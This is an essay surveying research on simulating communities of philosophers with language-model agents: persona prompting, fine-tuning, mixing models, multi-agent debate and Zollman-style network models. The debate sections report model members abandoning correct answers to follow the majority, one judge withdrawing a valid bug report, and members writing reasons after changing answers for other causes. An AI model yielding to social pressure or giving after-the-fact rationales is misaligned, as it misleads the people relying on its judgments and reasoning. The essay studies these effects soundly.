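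Drawing answers at random at a higher temperature would restore the right spread on each question if the model's probabilities matched the human frequencies, but separately drawn answers might contradict each other. A simulated philosopher could endorse physicalism on one question and immaterial souls on the next. More detailed profiles are a better remedy, because people who share a detailed profile differ less in their answers, which leaves less variation to lose. Shi and Haupt cite an experiment by Joon Sung Park and colleagues in which a model used interviews with 1,052 people to predict their answers with 85 percent accuracy, about as well as people reproduce their own answers later.

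A community's designer can also assign the views directly. If the prompts create virtue ethicists, deontologists and consequentialists in the same proportions as among real philosophers, the community will have the right spread of views on normative ethics. Shi and Haupt's findings then matter for the views that the prompts don't specify, which the model will fill in by predicting what such a person most likely thinks. These can include important assumptions, like the one Gettier exposed, which nobody had thought to write down.

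### Good averages and a narrow spread

Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. They used a survey about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful theories describe the world as it is, in which 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science rated 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist", from 0 to 100 percent. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, which was released before the survey results appeared, impersonate each participant. They gave the model each physicist's field, years of experience and type of research, but for each philosopher they gave it only the position that person had chosen in the debate.

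The average ratings of humans and machines differed by 8.4 percentage points for the physicists and 8.9 for the philosophers. The largest gap, 24.6 points, was in the physicists' ratings of the claim that general relativity is only a useful tool. Physicists were more realist than philosophers of science among both humans and machines, but the difference was smaller among the machines.

These results are compatible with Shi and Haupt's. A model that gives the average answer for each profile will reproduce the population's average but lose the spread within each profile. This is roughly what happened here. The human ratings had a larger standard deviation than the machines' on all 30 statements, by an average of 14.7 points for physicists and 12.2 for philosophers. The machines' ratings clustered around a moderate value, while the humans' ratings were spread fairly evenly over the scale or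 clustered near one end. Individuals' ratings often matched poorly with those of their impersonators.

The machines were also more coherent than the humans, in that they were less likely to agree with both realist and anti-realist statements. But a physicist who agrees with both, believing firmly in electrons while regarding general relativity as only a tool, may have noticed something about the difference between particles and theories. A community whose realists all accept every realist claim has fewer members who might point this out.

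Adding members does not help much. In *The Chameleon's Limit*, Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 1,144 invented personas, each with 26 attributes such as age and hobbies, and compared their answers to a personality test with those of 2,058 real people. At default settings, most of the simulated populations formed clusters, while the humans were spread evenly. Increasing the number of personas from 50 to 1,100 hardly changed how much of the human range they covered. This suggests that the temperature setting does not fully explain the lost variety, although the models were mostly small and none was a leading proprietary system.

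The models that followed their personas most closely also turned them into caricatures. In the most extreme case, personas with high and low levels of a trait differed by 13.7 standard deviations on average. Xiao and colleagues compare this with ordinary differences between groups of people, which are usually below half a standard deviation. The comparison is a little unfair, because people selected for very high or very low levels of a trait would also differ a lot. But a gap of 13.7 standard deviations means there was hardly any variation within each group.

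On 131 moral scenarios, they found almost the opposite problem. A persona's political ideology explained at most half a percent of the variance in its moral judgments, so labelling it conservative or liberal made almost no difference. Shi and Haupt's specialisms, by contrast, had an enormous effect, often where the label and the answer share a word, as with philosophy of biology and the biological view of persons. A label may have little effect unless its wording is obviously connected to the question. If so, a simulated Thomist would give recognizably Thomist answers mainly when a question mentions God or natural law.

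### Reading lists and fine-tuning

A designer can give members different books as well as different labels. One Stoic might start with Epictetus and another with Marcus Aurelius, and each could quote and reinterpret passages that are not in the other's context window. Some evidence suggests that supplying texts widens the range of what a model writes. *Epistemic Diversity and Knowledge Collapse in Large Language Models* found that models' answers contained more varied claims when the models first retrieved relevant documents, though the size of the increase differed by cultural context. Newer models made more varied claims than older ones, but still less varied than those found through a web search. However, the experiment measured the variety of claims, and two members can draw different facts from different books while judging arguments in the same way.

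Fine-tuning changes the model itself. In an early attempt, researchers trained GPT-3 further on the writings of Daniel Dennett, the philosopher of mind, and put ten philosophical questions to both the model and Dennett. For each question, readers had to pick Dennett's answer from five answers, four of them written by the model. *Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) reports that 25 experts on his work succeeded 51 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing, and that people with no background in philosophy did little better than chance. Even this old model could often pass for Dennett, but the test did not measure whether it could find a mistake in his theories or invent a new defence of them.

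Fine-tuning a model on a whole philosophical school can take very little material. *StoicLLM* (2026) fine-tunes two small models on 100, 200 or 300 examples and compares them with versions that were not fine-tuned, all under the instruction "Be a stoic philosopher." One version in the comparison is only given some examples in its prompt. This matters because a few hundred examples may teach a model little more than a Stoic tone. Three larger models grade the answers, and they also learned about Stoicism partly from popular summaries.

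Shi and Haupt tried to make Llama 3.1 8B more like real philosophers by fine-tuning it on 3,434 answers that 226 philosophers had given to the 2009 PhilPapers Survey. They used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make one more likely and the other less likely. In each pair, the preferred answer was the philosopher's own and the other was its opposite.

Afterwards the correlations between answers more closely resembled those among human philosophers, and a measure of the distance between the two distributions of correlations fell by 60 percent. But the overall variance of the answers dropped from 0.042 to 0.028, and on 15 questions every simulated philosopher gave the same answer. Variety did increase on some questions, such as whether there is a distinction between analytic and synthetic truths.

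Shi and Haupt suggest that the model may have had too little data, fitted it too closely, or learned to look for a single correct answer. The mathematics of the method makes the last explanation plausible. The 2009 data did not include the philosophers' backgrounds. Suppose that the model cannot tell a group of philosophers apart, and that 60 percent of them accept a view while 40 percent reject it. The training is at its optimum when

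1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = 0.6,

where Δ is how far the training has shifted the log-odds towards acceptance and β is a setting that the experimenters choose. Shi and Haupt set β to 0.1. Then Δ is ln(0.6/0.4)/0.1, or about 4.05, and a model that began undecided would end up favouring acceptance by about 58 to 1. Their training run may have been too short to get that far, but it pushed the model in this direction. A 60–40 dispute among philosophers would turn into something close to unanimity, which a higher temperature would then do little to undo.

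Xiao and colleagues also found that training models to play characters narrowed the simulated population in both cases they examined. In one, 84 percent of answers to the personality test were the neutral middle option after training, although the same model gave the most varied moral judgments of the eight models. A designer who fine-tunes one model per school should therefore check the variety within each school as well as the differences between schools, since the ancient Stoics, for example, disagreed with one another.

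### Models from different developers

If copies of one model share too much, designers could use models from several companies instead. How much this adds depends on how far the models' leanings differ. David Freeborn, a philosopher at Northeastern University's London campus, gave the PhilPapers Survey to a range of leading models. Northeastern University's *What Philosophical Views do AIs Take?* reports that most of them often agreed with each other even on questions that divide philosophers. Freeborn said they "compress the disagreement space", which surprised him because companies market models such as Claude and Grok so differently. The models tended to favour vegetarianism or veganism, and their answers resembled the clusters of beliefs associated with effective altruism and with the Bayesian rationalist movement.

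Similarly, *LLMs views on philosophy 2026* (2026) gave each model the survey five times at ordinary temperature settings. Every model accepted a priori knowledge (knowledge that doesn't depend on experience) in every run. No model chose to push the man off the footbridge, while 22 percent of human respondents did. The models favored revising society's racial categories in 83 percent of answers, compared with 32 percent of philosophers. In Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about whether to decline some money because a reliable predictor has already anticipated the choice, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 declined it every time.

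Freeborn warns against calling these answers beliefs, since models often play a role and may change their answers under pressure. *Thinking About Thinking With Machines That Think* offers a way to understand this by treating a model's output as a sample from many possible authors. Post-training, the later stage that turns a text predictor into a product, has made a helpful assistant dominant among them. The surveys mostly measure that assistant. A prompt for a ruthless utilitarian can certainly get one of these models to endorse pushing the man off the footbridge, but the agreement is more worrying when a member has to use its own judgment, for instance about whether an objection succeeds.

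Models from different companies still differ in some ways. When Shi and Haupt's models guessed philosophers' views on religion, the typical error was 0.19 on their scale for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.69 for Llama 3.1 8B. *The Economist* gave 25 models a questionnaire about moral and social values, and according to the investor Tunguz, most gave secular and individualist answers but differed surprisingly widely within that range. But Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, document that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests. Different models' mistakes also overlap. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that ten model judges provided only about as much information as 3.5 independent ones.

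The benefit also depends on how the group is organized. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) compared idea-generating groups that used one model with groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Mixing models raised the diversity of ideas by 34 and 15 percent in two arrangements that gave some members more authority than others, but lowered it by 4 percent in groups of equals. In the mixed groups, each role always went to the same model, so these figures may partly reflect which model was in charge.

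### Models that have read other books

The deepest differences would come from training models from scratch on different collections of texts. Historians and linguists have begun to build such models for their own purposes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which trains models on Polish texts from before 1918, describes two larger projects. Ranke-4B is a family of models with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946, trained on 80 billion tokens (words or parts of words). TypewriterLM was trained on 54 billion tokens of English written before 1913. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares models that include others with cutoff dates of 1875, 1900 and 1930.

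Training data that ends in 1913 does not include the case of the ten coins, the trolley problem or any of the standard replies to them. It also lacks nearly all of analytic philosophy, the tradition behind most of the PhilPapers questions. If a model trained on this data objected to the definition of knowledge as justified true belief, the objection could not come from Gettier's paper, provided that no later text had slipped in. A persona prompt cannot rule out that source.

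Such models are much smaller than the leading ones and were trained on far less text, so they may be too weak to do good philosophy. The Polish base model only continues text it is given. To make such a model converse, its builders have to train it on example conversations, and if they take those from a modern assistant, they may bring back some of the leanings they wanted to avoid. The designers of a philosophical community might have to choose between independent members and members who argue well.

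For non-Western traditions, the nearest thing is *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a model trained on pre-modern works in Classical Chinese. Its training text includes no Kant or Mill, but it is meant for research on historical language and knowledge cutoffs, and nobody has shown that it can sustain a philosophical argument. Evidence on how well ordinary models represent such traditions is just as thin. The PhilPapers respondents are mostly analytic philosophers who publish in English, and nearly three quarters of Shi and Haupt's sample were North American, so their results can't show how well a model can represent a Hegelian or a Buddhist. Variety shrank even in simulations of the kind of philosophers whose work fills English-language journals, so it would be optimistic to expect better for traditions with less training text.

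### Defending a tradition or reciting it

In *Do Androids Question Electric Sheep?*, Ma (2025) assembled a panel of Socrates, Plato, Aristotle, Confucius and Laozi, all played by one model, DeepSeek-V3, to answer questions about tables of data. Socrates questions assumptions, Confucius harmonizes the others' views, and Laozi looks for simplicity. The panel scored 89.6 at checking scientific claims, compared with 83.3 for the model alone, but its accuracy at checking claims against Wikipedia was 47 percent, compared with 75 percent for the model alone. The effect of the personas remains unclear because the members also discussed their answers, and a financial table offers little scope for applying Laozi's philosophy. Ma concedes that the personas may only be following their prompts and not reasoning in authentic philosophical styles.

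The Confucian in the cast list, whose job is to harmonize, is unlikely to revive the tradition's famous dispute between Mencius, who held that human nature is good, and Xunzi, who held that it is bad. Similarly, a stereotyped Kantian will say that one must never lie, even to a murderer who asks where a friend is hiding, because that is what people remember about Kant. Many actual Kantians think Kant misapplied his own principle here, and explain why. To defend a tradition, a member has to know which parts of it can be given up.

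Using a case that the literature doesn't discuss can help show whether a model is defending a theory or reciting it. In *Triangles, Justice, and AI*, Asghari and Bialy invented a society of sentient geometric shapes and asked seven models to apply two theories of justice to it. John Rawls's theory allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst off, while Robert Nozick's treats a distribution as just if people acquired and exchanged their holdings fairly. The test separated recalling the theories from applying them and reflecting on them. One model showed a sophisticated understanding, while others gave confused or generic answers. Some models can therefore do more than recite, but a designer has to test each one to find out which.

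If the community is meant to correct errors, the test should also include an objection that is new to the member. A good defender might find a reply, weaken a principle, or admit that the objection damages the position. A weak defender will repeat slogans or give in at once. A community that judges traditions by how well their members argue would then abandon Kantianism because its only Kantian defended it badly.

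## What conversation does to disagreement

Even if a designer fills a community with members who hold different views, those differences can disappear once the members start to talk. Most of the evidence comes from multi-agent debate, a procedure that Yilun Du and colleagues proposed in 2023 to get more accurate answers from language models. It is in effect a small, fast version of the drafting, exchange and criticism that a simulated community would need.

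### A round of debate

In round 0, several members answer the same question without seeing one another's work. In round 1, a program shows each member its own answer together with the others' answers and reasoning, and prompts it to keep or change its answer. The members usually do this two or three times. The program then takes the most common final answer as the group's.

Suppose five members debate what knowledge is. Four define it as justified true belief, and the fifth raises Gettier's case of Smith and the ten coins. The counterexample may persuade the other four, as Gettier's paper persuaded many philosophers. But the group can also agree for reasons that have little to do with the argument. The fifth member may drop its objection because the other four disagree, or because one of them says it is 98 percent sure. Or all five may settle on the statement that knowledge is justified true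 belief "in most ordinary cases", which hints at the objection but omits the case that made it convincing.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, found that members of teams made up of ten copies of one small model often followed the majority, even though they were warned that the others might be wrong. In the most extreme case, members adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5 percent of the time. Seeing two other members had almost as much effect as seeing nine. Members also leaned towards the most confident member, though this may be partly because it was listed first. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On hard arithmetic problems, copies of Qwen2.5-7B reported 98 percent confidence on average but got 56 percent right, and those with right answers were only 2.4 points more confident than those with wrong answers.

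### Persuaded or outnumbered

A transcript rarely shows why a member changed its answer, because even a member that merely gives in will usually write down a reason. Experimenters therefore run the same round several times from the same first answers, withholding something different each time.

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tested five copies of GPT-4o on 1,040 multiple-choice exam questions on which the copies disagreed. When each copy reconsidered its answer alone, 37 percent of the answers changed. A study without this control would have attributed those changes to conversation. Of the remaining answers, 29 percent changed when the copy saw the others' answers without their reasons, which looks like conformity. In another 487 cases, a copy kept its answer after seeing the others' answers alone and switched only after reading their reasoning.

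Those 487 cases are the most likely to reflect persuasion, but the persuasive arguments were often bad. The copies went from wrong to right in 146 cases, from right to wrong in 166, and from one wrong answer to another in 175. Hao and colleagues also tested different messages on questions where GPT-4o was easily misled. It adopted a wrong answer 64 percent of the time when shown only that answer, 78 percent when the answer came with text that solved nothing, and 87 percent when it came with a plausible but mistaken argument. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash the figures were 20, 12 and 37 percent. That model was apparently better at ignoring empty text, but a specific bad argument still made it more likely to adopt the wrong answer.

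Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, studied when members of a debate change their answers. They ran debates among three copies of a model, using three small open models and 2,400 questions about knowledge, values and safety. Where a member had changed its answer, they returned to that point and made it answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65 percent of the changes still appeared, compared with 22 percent when members reconsidered alone. The other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. This suggests that members often write their explanation for a change after the decision is made.

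However, the reasoning that members read did matter. It moved Qwen3.5-9B about twice as far as the bare answer did, and it accounted for roughly two thirds of a message's influence on questions about values in all three models. Describing the source as having a strong track record added more to a message's influence than describing it as a professor, and a professor with a poor record had less influence than a source with no description. Deferring more to track records than to titles is sensible, but nobody could compile those records for most philosophical questions.

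A member can also go along with the group while still holding the information behind its old answer. In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) asked models questions such as what the capital is of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. To answer, a model has to link the church to Spain and Spain to Madrid, but nobody in the conversation writes the word "Spain". Three scripted colleagues then gave the same wrong answer, such as Rome. The share of answers that models abandoned ranged from 8 to 90 percent, depending on the model.

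Ni and Zou decoded the models' internal activity into words as they gave their second answer. In three of the four models, members that had given in still showed clear traces of the original link, Spain. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, showed them only when the researchers hid or removed its earlier answer. This doesn't prove that the members still believed the answer was Madrid, since a model can work out "Spain" from the question alone. But it does mean that a count of members that gave in can include some that never dropped the premise behind their first answer.

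### One round erases most of it

In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), seven models from seven companies judged whether 600 short computer programs were correct. They first gave verdicts in private, then in three rounds each saw the others' verdicts and up to 400 characters of their reasoning. Shu could follow 291 of the programs through all three rounds. The models were unanimous on 39.5 percent of these at the start, 95.2 percent after one round and 99.3 percent after three. The accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 91.8 to 92.4 percent. In the first round, 96 percent of the changes in verdict were towards the majority the model had seen.

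Shu then repeated the first round with parts of the conversation missing, and compared the results on 280 programs.

| What the judges had seen | Unanimous verdicts |
|---|---|
| Nothing (first verdicts, in private) | 43% |
| Invented verdicts, drawn at random | 78% |
| Only a request to look again | 84% |
| The others' real verdicts, without reasons | 90% |
| The others' real verdicts, with reasons | 94% |

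Most of the convergence happened without conversation. Seven judges, each a different model, came to agree on most programs when they were simply asked to look again. Seeing the others' verdicts mainly influenced which way a judge moved, and even when those verdicts were random, about nine in ten changes followed the majority shown. Reasons added only four points. In one case, a judge that had correctly spotted a bug withdrew its objection, explaining that "the majority of reviewers correctly identified this as a correct implementation."

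This matters to anyone checking the group's work afterwards. Before the debate, the majority was wrong about 24 programs, but the judges had split on 16 of those, so a checker could have looked there first. After three rounds, the majority was wrong about 22, and the judges were unanimous on all of them. Shu also tried replacing one judge's vote with the result of running the program on a few tests. With seven voters, this can change the outcome only when the vote is four to three. It corrected the outcome in 8 of 2,037 trials before the debate and in none afterwards, though all eight came from two programs, so this check was of little use even before the debate.

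The 291 programs were also easier than average, because Shu had to drop any program for which at least one judge failed to give a readable verdict, and those programs were disproportionately contested. Removing the judge responsible for most of the failures left the pattern unchanged, but the experiment can't show what debate does to the hardest cases.

A checker who arrives after the debate could instead try to overrule the majority. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) studies when this is wise. According to Shu, a model in that study that read the whole debate was wrong more often than right when it overturned a majority, while a more cautious trained rule was right about 81 percent of the time. Shu's own advice is to check the private verdicts before anyone reconsiders.

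### Losing the facts

Unlike those experiments, which counted only answers, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Deliberative Illusion*, also counted facts, and they chose questions closer to ethics. Their cases were 710 stories on which human judges disagreed, from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and 1,044 contested issues from the news. They broke the background to each case into short factual statements and marked the ones that could change a reader's judgment. Copies of GPT-4.1, Gemini 3 or Qwen 3.5 each received some of the facts and an initial position, then talked in groups for three rounds.

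By the end, between 22 and 72 percent of the important facts no longer appeared in any member's contributions, depending on the model, the type of case and who could hear whom. Conversation seemed to cause much of this loss. On the news issues, GPT-4.1 lost 68 percent of the important facts when all members could hear each other, but only 19 percent over three rounds without interaction. The facts that remained were more abstract than those that disappeared.

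Positions converged at the same time. Wan and colleagues measured their variety by the entropy of the members' stances,

H = −Σ p log p,

where p is the share of members who take each side. It is highest when the members divide evenly and zero when they all agree, and it fell from round to round. The final majority matched the answer that the same model gives when asked directly in 59 to 76 percent of cases. On yes-or-no questions this is a modest pull, but it suggests that conversation draws members back towards their shared prior, even when the designer has started them off in different places.

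Some loss of facts is healthy, since a good discussion drops side issues, and a member that stops mentioning a fact may still have it in its context window. But GPT-5 judged that the surviving facts would give a misleading picture of the case about six times in ten. The group also got 19 percent wrong on a set of easier cases that a single model judged correctly when it had all the facts. Telling members to be stubborn kept their positions apart but did little to preserve the facts. This is worrying for philosophy, where an argument often depends on concrete details. For example, without the coins, the job and the president's mistaken prediction, Gettier's first case is reduced to the claim that a justified belief can be true by luck.

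### Collapses and corrections

If members never talked, they would lose the corrections that discussion can bring, as Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) show in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*. They followed 6,925 debates on exam questions, each among three copies of one model. They call it a collapse when a majority that was right at the start ends up wrong, and a correction when the opposite happens. They counted 253 collapses, more than half of which began in the first round.

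They then replayed 6,525 of the debates to see what would have happened if the group had always kept its first answer. That would have prevented 251 collapses but lost 804 corrections, lowering accuracy by 8.5 points. Stopping every debate would be worthwhile only to someone who thinks a collapse is at least 3.2 times as bad as a missed correction. A more selective rule, which stopped a debate when the majority changed in the first round, did better on a separate set of 1,255 debates with many collapses, preventing 74 collapses and losing 56 corrections. It still lost corrections because an early change of mind may be the start of either a collapse or a correction.

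Conversation can't be credited with all 804 corrections, because a model can also correct its first answer by reconsidering alone. When Hao and colleagues compared the two, GPT-4o's majority vote was right on 77.35 percent of questions whether the copies had reconsidered alone or read one another's reasoning. In Bertalanič and Fortuna's experiment, reconsidering alone was better. Copies of Qwen2.5-7B got 66.7 percent of hard exam questions right after reconsidering alone and 60.7 percent after debating, although debate used nearly three times as much text. On arithmetic, they did better after reading solutions to unrelated problems than after reading one another's solutions. The gap between reconsidering alone and debating was widest for Ministral-3-8B on arithmetic, at 48 percent versus 21 percent, but a tight limit on answer length may explain part of that. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear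 difference.

Li and colleagues found the reverse in a follow-up. Private revision was between 1.4 and 4.8 points less accurate than debate when they counted ties as wrong. When they gave ties partial credit, the difference ranged from 1.6 points in favour of debate to 0.4 points against it. Much of debate's advantage therefore came from breaking ties. Unlike a group that has to give a single answer, a community of philosophers can often leave ties unbroken.

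Some evidence also suggests that members respond to the truth and not only to how many colleagues hold an answer. Hao and colleagues compared copies that started out right with copies that started out wrong but had at least one colleague with the right answer. After they adjusted for how much support each copy's first answer had, the wrong copies switched to the right answer 33 percent of the time on seeing the others' answers, while the right ones switched to a wrong answer 24 percent of the time. But the number of correct colleagues mattered a great deal. In a constructed test, a copy answered correctly 6 percent of the time when none of its four colleagues had the right answer and 14 percent when one did, so a lone Gettier would have made only a small difference. The figure rose to 61 percent with two correct colleagues and 89 percent with three.

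### How accuracy can rise while dissent disappears

Suppose that five members answer 100 questions and split four to one on every question, with the majority right on 80 and wrong on 20. The average member is right 68 percent of the time. If every lone dissenter then joins the majority, the average rises to 80 percent, but a majority vote would already have got 80 questions right. Suppose instead that the dissenter wins the others over with a good argument on five of the 20 questions, and the other dissenters still join the majority. The group's score rises to 85 percent, which is a real improvement. But the members now agree on every answer, so their agreement can't help anyone tell the 15 wrong answers from the 85 right ones.

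Batra and colleagues' results resemble the second case. Debate improved on the initial majority vote by about one percentage point in two models and by an uncertain half point in the third. In all three, it also made unanimous errors 3 to 7 points more common than private reconsideration did. After twelve rounds, 94 to 99 percent of the initially divided groups were unanimous, compared with about 36 percent of the groups whose members had reconsidered alone. At that stage, three debaters were worth barely more than one independent voter, according to a standard formula for correlated votes, which discounts members who tend to be right and wrong together.

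### Members who hardly move

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) found almost the opposite problem. When models debated in groups of two or three, they ended with the option they had started with in 92 to 97 percent of comparisons. The study used newer models (three versions of GPT-5.6, plus Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling) and 50 survey questions that have no agreed right answer, such as whether university matters more for a boy than for a girl.

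The instructions did change how agreeable the members sounded. Members reported strong agreement in 71 to 96 percent of their replies when Qian told them to seek common ground, but in only 10 to 19 percent when Qian told them to stress-test each other's positions. Qian also secretly instructed some members to oppose whatever they had just read. Their partners disagreed more in response, but changed their option in 7.7 percent of cases, compared with 6.4 percent in ordinary debates.

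These debates may not have contained much disagreement to begin with, so it is unclear how much survived. Without any instruction about tone, members strongly agreed with most of what they read. The secret opposition did put pressure on them, though, and they mostly kept their positions.

One reason may be that they could see their earlier answers. Qwen3.8-27B gave the option it had chosen a probability of 46 percent when it read only the question, and 93 percent when it could also see its own answer. Ni and Zou found a similar effect in a smaller model, which gave in to the scripted majority 8 percent of the time when it could see its earlier answer and 89 percent when they hid it. A written record seems to make a model less likely to abandon its position in response to bad arguments, and presumably good ones too. But the members in Bertalanič and Fortuna's study could also see their own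 answers and still followed the majority.

A community whose members never change their minds would fail Longino's condition of uptake, however varied its opinions. When Qian's members conceded a point outright, they usually changed their answer too. One switched because its partner pointed out the ordinary reading of the question, which it had not considered. Qian thinks such moments are rare because all the members have the same prompt and knowledge, and suggests giving them different information. This is a reason to give members separate reading lists rather than rely on different personalities.

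### From exam questions to philosophy

Most of these tasks had known answers. Without a known answer, nobody can tell whether a change of mind is a collapse or a correction. If a simulated Kantian becomes a consequentialist after three rounds, the transcript will contain reasons for switching. The controls can show whether it would have switched without reading them, but not whether it was right to switch.

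Following the majority was also a fairly good policy on these tasks, since the majority vote of Shu's judges was right about 92 percent of the time. On a philosophical question, though, a majority of copies may reflect little more than their shared prior, in which case a dissenter gains nothing by giving in. In this respect, the experiments probably understate the harm that conformity would do to philosophers.

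In other respects they may overstate it. Many of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and stronger ones may be harder to sway. The evidence on this is mixed. Li and colleagues found that more reasoning effort made both collapses and corrections rarer in one model without eliminating either, but in a preliminary test by Bertalanič and Fortuna, a model with 32 billion parameters followed the majority more than the smaller ones did. Qian's members were stubborn, but they were newer and were also answering questions of opinion, and it is hard to know which made the difference. The messages were also often very short. Shu's judges saw at most 400 characters of each colleague's reasoning, which is barely enough to state the case of the ten coins.

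The findings probably apply best to invalid steps and overlooked cases, which resemble bugs in a program. Even with bugs, the judge that had found one gave way to a vote. The findings apply least well to trade-offs between principles and intuitions. If members who began with different views all reach the same trade-off, private reconsideration and seeing the others' verdicts could explain most of the agreement.

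## Deciding who hears whom, and when

The designer of a simulated community decides who hears whom, because a member reads only what a program puts into its context window. In a human community, who hears whom depends largely on friendship, geography and fashion. In most of the debates where disagreement disappeared so quickly, every member saw everything, but a designer can limit what each member sees.

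### Four researchers and a new treatment

The idea that a group can do better when its members hear less comes from a 1998 model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In his example, four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. Researchers A, B, C and D assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to the new treatment being better. Each works on the treatment they favour, so only C and D test the new one. Suppose the new treatment is better, but C and D both get discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse.

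By Bayes's rule, each such result multiplies the odds on the new treatment by 0.4/0.6, or two thirds. If all four hear both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. Nobody then favours the new treatment, so nobody tests it again. Since results from the old treatment give no information about the new one, the group permanently abandons the better treatment. The chance of this happening in the first round is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent. If D had heard only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the new treatment again.

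If the four sit in a ring, with C and D opposite each other, and each hears only the two people next to them, the chance that the whole group has given up on the better treatment after two rounds is about 7 percent, compared with 25 percent when everyone hears everyone. But if C and D sit side by side, they discourage each other, and the first-round risk is 16 percent again.

The general version is called a bandit model, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits. The known method succeeds half the time. The uncertain one succeeds with probability 0.5 + ε, but the agents know only that its rate is either 0.5 + ε or 0.5 − ε. In each round, every agent tries its preferred method n times, sees its own results and its neighbours', and updates. If the uncertain method succeeds k times out of n, the odds that it is the better one are multiplied by

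((0.5 + ε) / (0.5 − ε))^(2k − n).

An agent whose probability drops below one half goes back to the known method and produces no more useful data.

Zollman ran this model 10,000 times for each of several networks. Agents arranged in a ring settled on the better method more often than agents who all heard one another, but took much longer. He then tried every possible network of three to six agents. Among the six-agent networks, the share of possible connections present predicted failure better than any other common measure of a network's shape. After a disappointing round, about four times as many agents changed methods in the fully connected network of six as in the most reliable one. When only one agent was still testing the better method, that agent was almost three times as likely to abandon it in the next round if the network was fully connected.

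The sparser groups preserve what Zollman later called transient diversity. In a passage quoted in Concept Cartography's *transient diversity*, he explains that the diversity should last long enough to stop people discarding theories too quickly, but not so long that they never converge. Either limiting information or giving people extreme initial beliefs can achieve this, but doing both makes the disagreement too stable. A designer who gives members stubborn personas and keeps them apart may therefore get schools that never learn from one another.

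Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, recount Zollman's example of too much communication harming research. In 1954 an influential but flawed study by Palmer convinced doctors that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and research on bacteria as a cause of ulcers stopped for decades. But the bacterial hypothesis seems to have lost most of its supporters before the study appeared, so too much communication was probably not to blame.

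### A narrow range of conditions

In Zollman's simulations, the two methods were almost equally good, with success rates of 0.5 and 0.501. At those rates, a batch of 1,000 trials of the better method produces fewer than 500 successes about 46 percent of the time. If the better method's rate is 0.525, that happens only about 5 percent of the time, so there are few misleading results for a sparse network to keep from spreading.

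Rosenstock, Bruner and O’Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the model over a much wider range of settings. With ten agents and batches of 1,000, the ring's advantage was less than two percentage points when the better method's rate was 0.51, and it vanished at 0.525. The advantage was also smaller in larger groups. With 100 agents and Zollman's original rates, the fully connected group found the better method 99.12 percent of the time and the ring 100 percent, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the full network. The ring was never less accurate, but under most conditions it was slower with little or no gain in accuracy.

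Rosenstock and colleagues also find it odd to withhold good data precisely when data are scarce. They prefer members who keep exploring the less promising method, or a standard for how much evidence a group needs before it settles. Wu and O'Connor consider several ways to preserve diversity and conclude that some are impractical or unethical to impose on human scientists, but they favour having funding bodies coordinate who studies what. The designer of a simulated community is in effect its only funding body, and could assign 47 of 100 members to the less promising theory, as in Kitcher's example, while letting everyone read everything. But members who read everything may drift towards the majority whatever their assignment.

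Philosophy probably lies closer to the narrow range than most subjects do, because rival theories often look about equally good and a hundred copies of one model may be equivalent to only a few independent members. Experiments on people give limited support. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, cites several in which limiting information sometimes helped groups find good solutions to difficult problems. However, Wu and O'Connor note that Mason and Watts found that sparsely connected groups generally did worse.

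### When members exchange arguments

The bandit model depends on the fact that only people who take a method seriously collect data on it. Similarly, repairs to a philosophical theory come mostly from people still working on it, so a theory that everyone drops early will look worse than it is.

Other features of the model carry over less well. Each trial of a treatment is a new random draw, so a hundred trials provide more evidence than one, and more data eventually outweigh a run of bad luck. Arguments don't accumulate in this way. If a hundred copies think of the case of the ten coins, the community still has only one counterexample, though one is enough to refute a theory. The closest equivalent to a run of bad luck is a bad argument that most members find convincing. Keeping members apart slows its spread, but that helps only if some of them would see the flaw when they heard the argument.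 If they are all copies with the same blind spot, they will still accept it, only later. Separation also slows the spread of good counterexamples.

Sharing arguments but withholding verdicts might avoid this. Zollman describes a classic model in which people guess in turn whether a bag contains more red or blue marbles. Each draws three marbles in private and hears the earlier guesses. Suppose you are fourth and draw two blue marbles and one red, but the first three people all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two reds, which cancels out your evidence, and the second person's guess makes red more likely. So you say "red" too, as will everyone after you, even if most of them draw more blue than red. The guesses after the second add almost nothing, because those people would have said "red" anyway. If everyone had shown their marbles, the group would have used all the evidence.

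A simulated community could likewise circulate objections without saying how many members accept them, how confident they are, or who wrote them. This should reduce the majority influence that Shu observed. It would not protect members from persuasive bad arguments, which misled GPT-4o more often than answers given without arguments did in Hao and colleagues' experiment.

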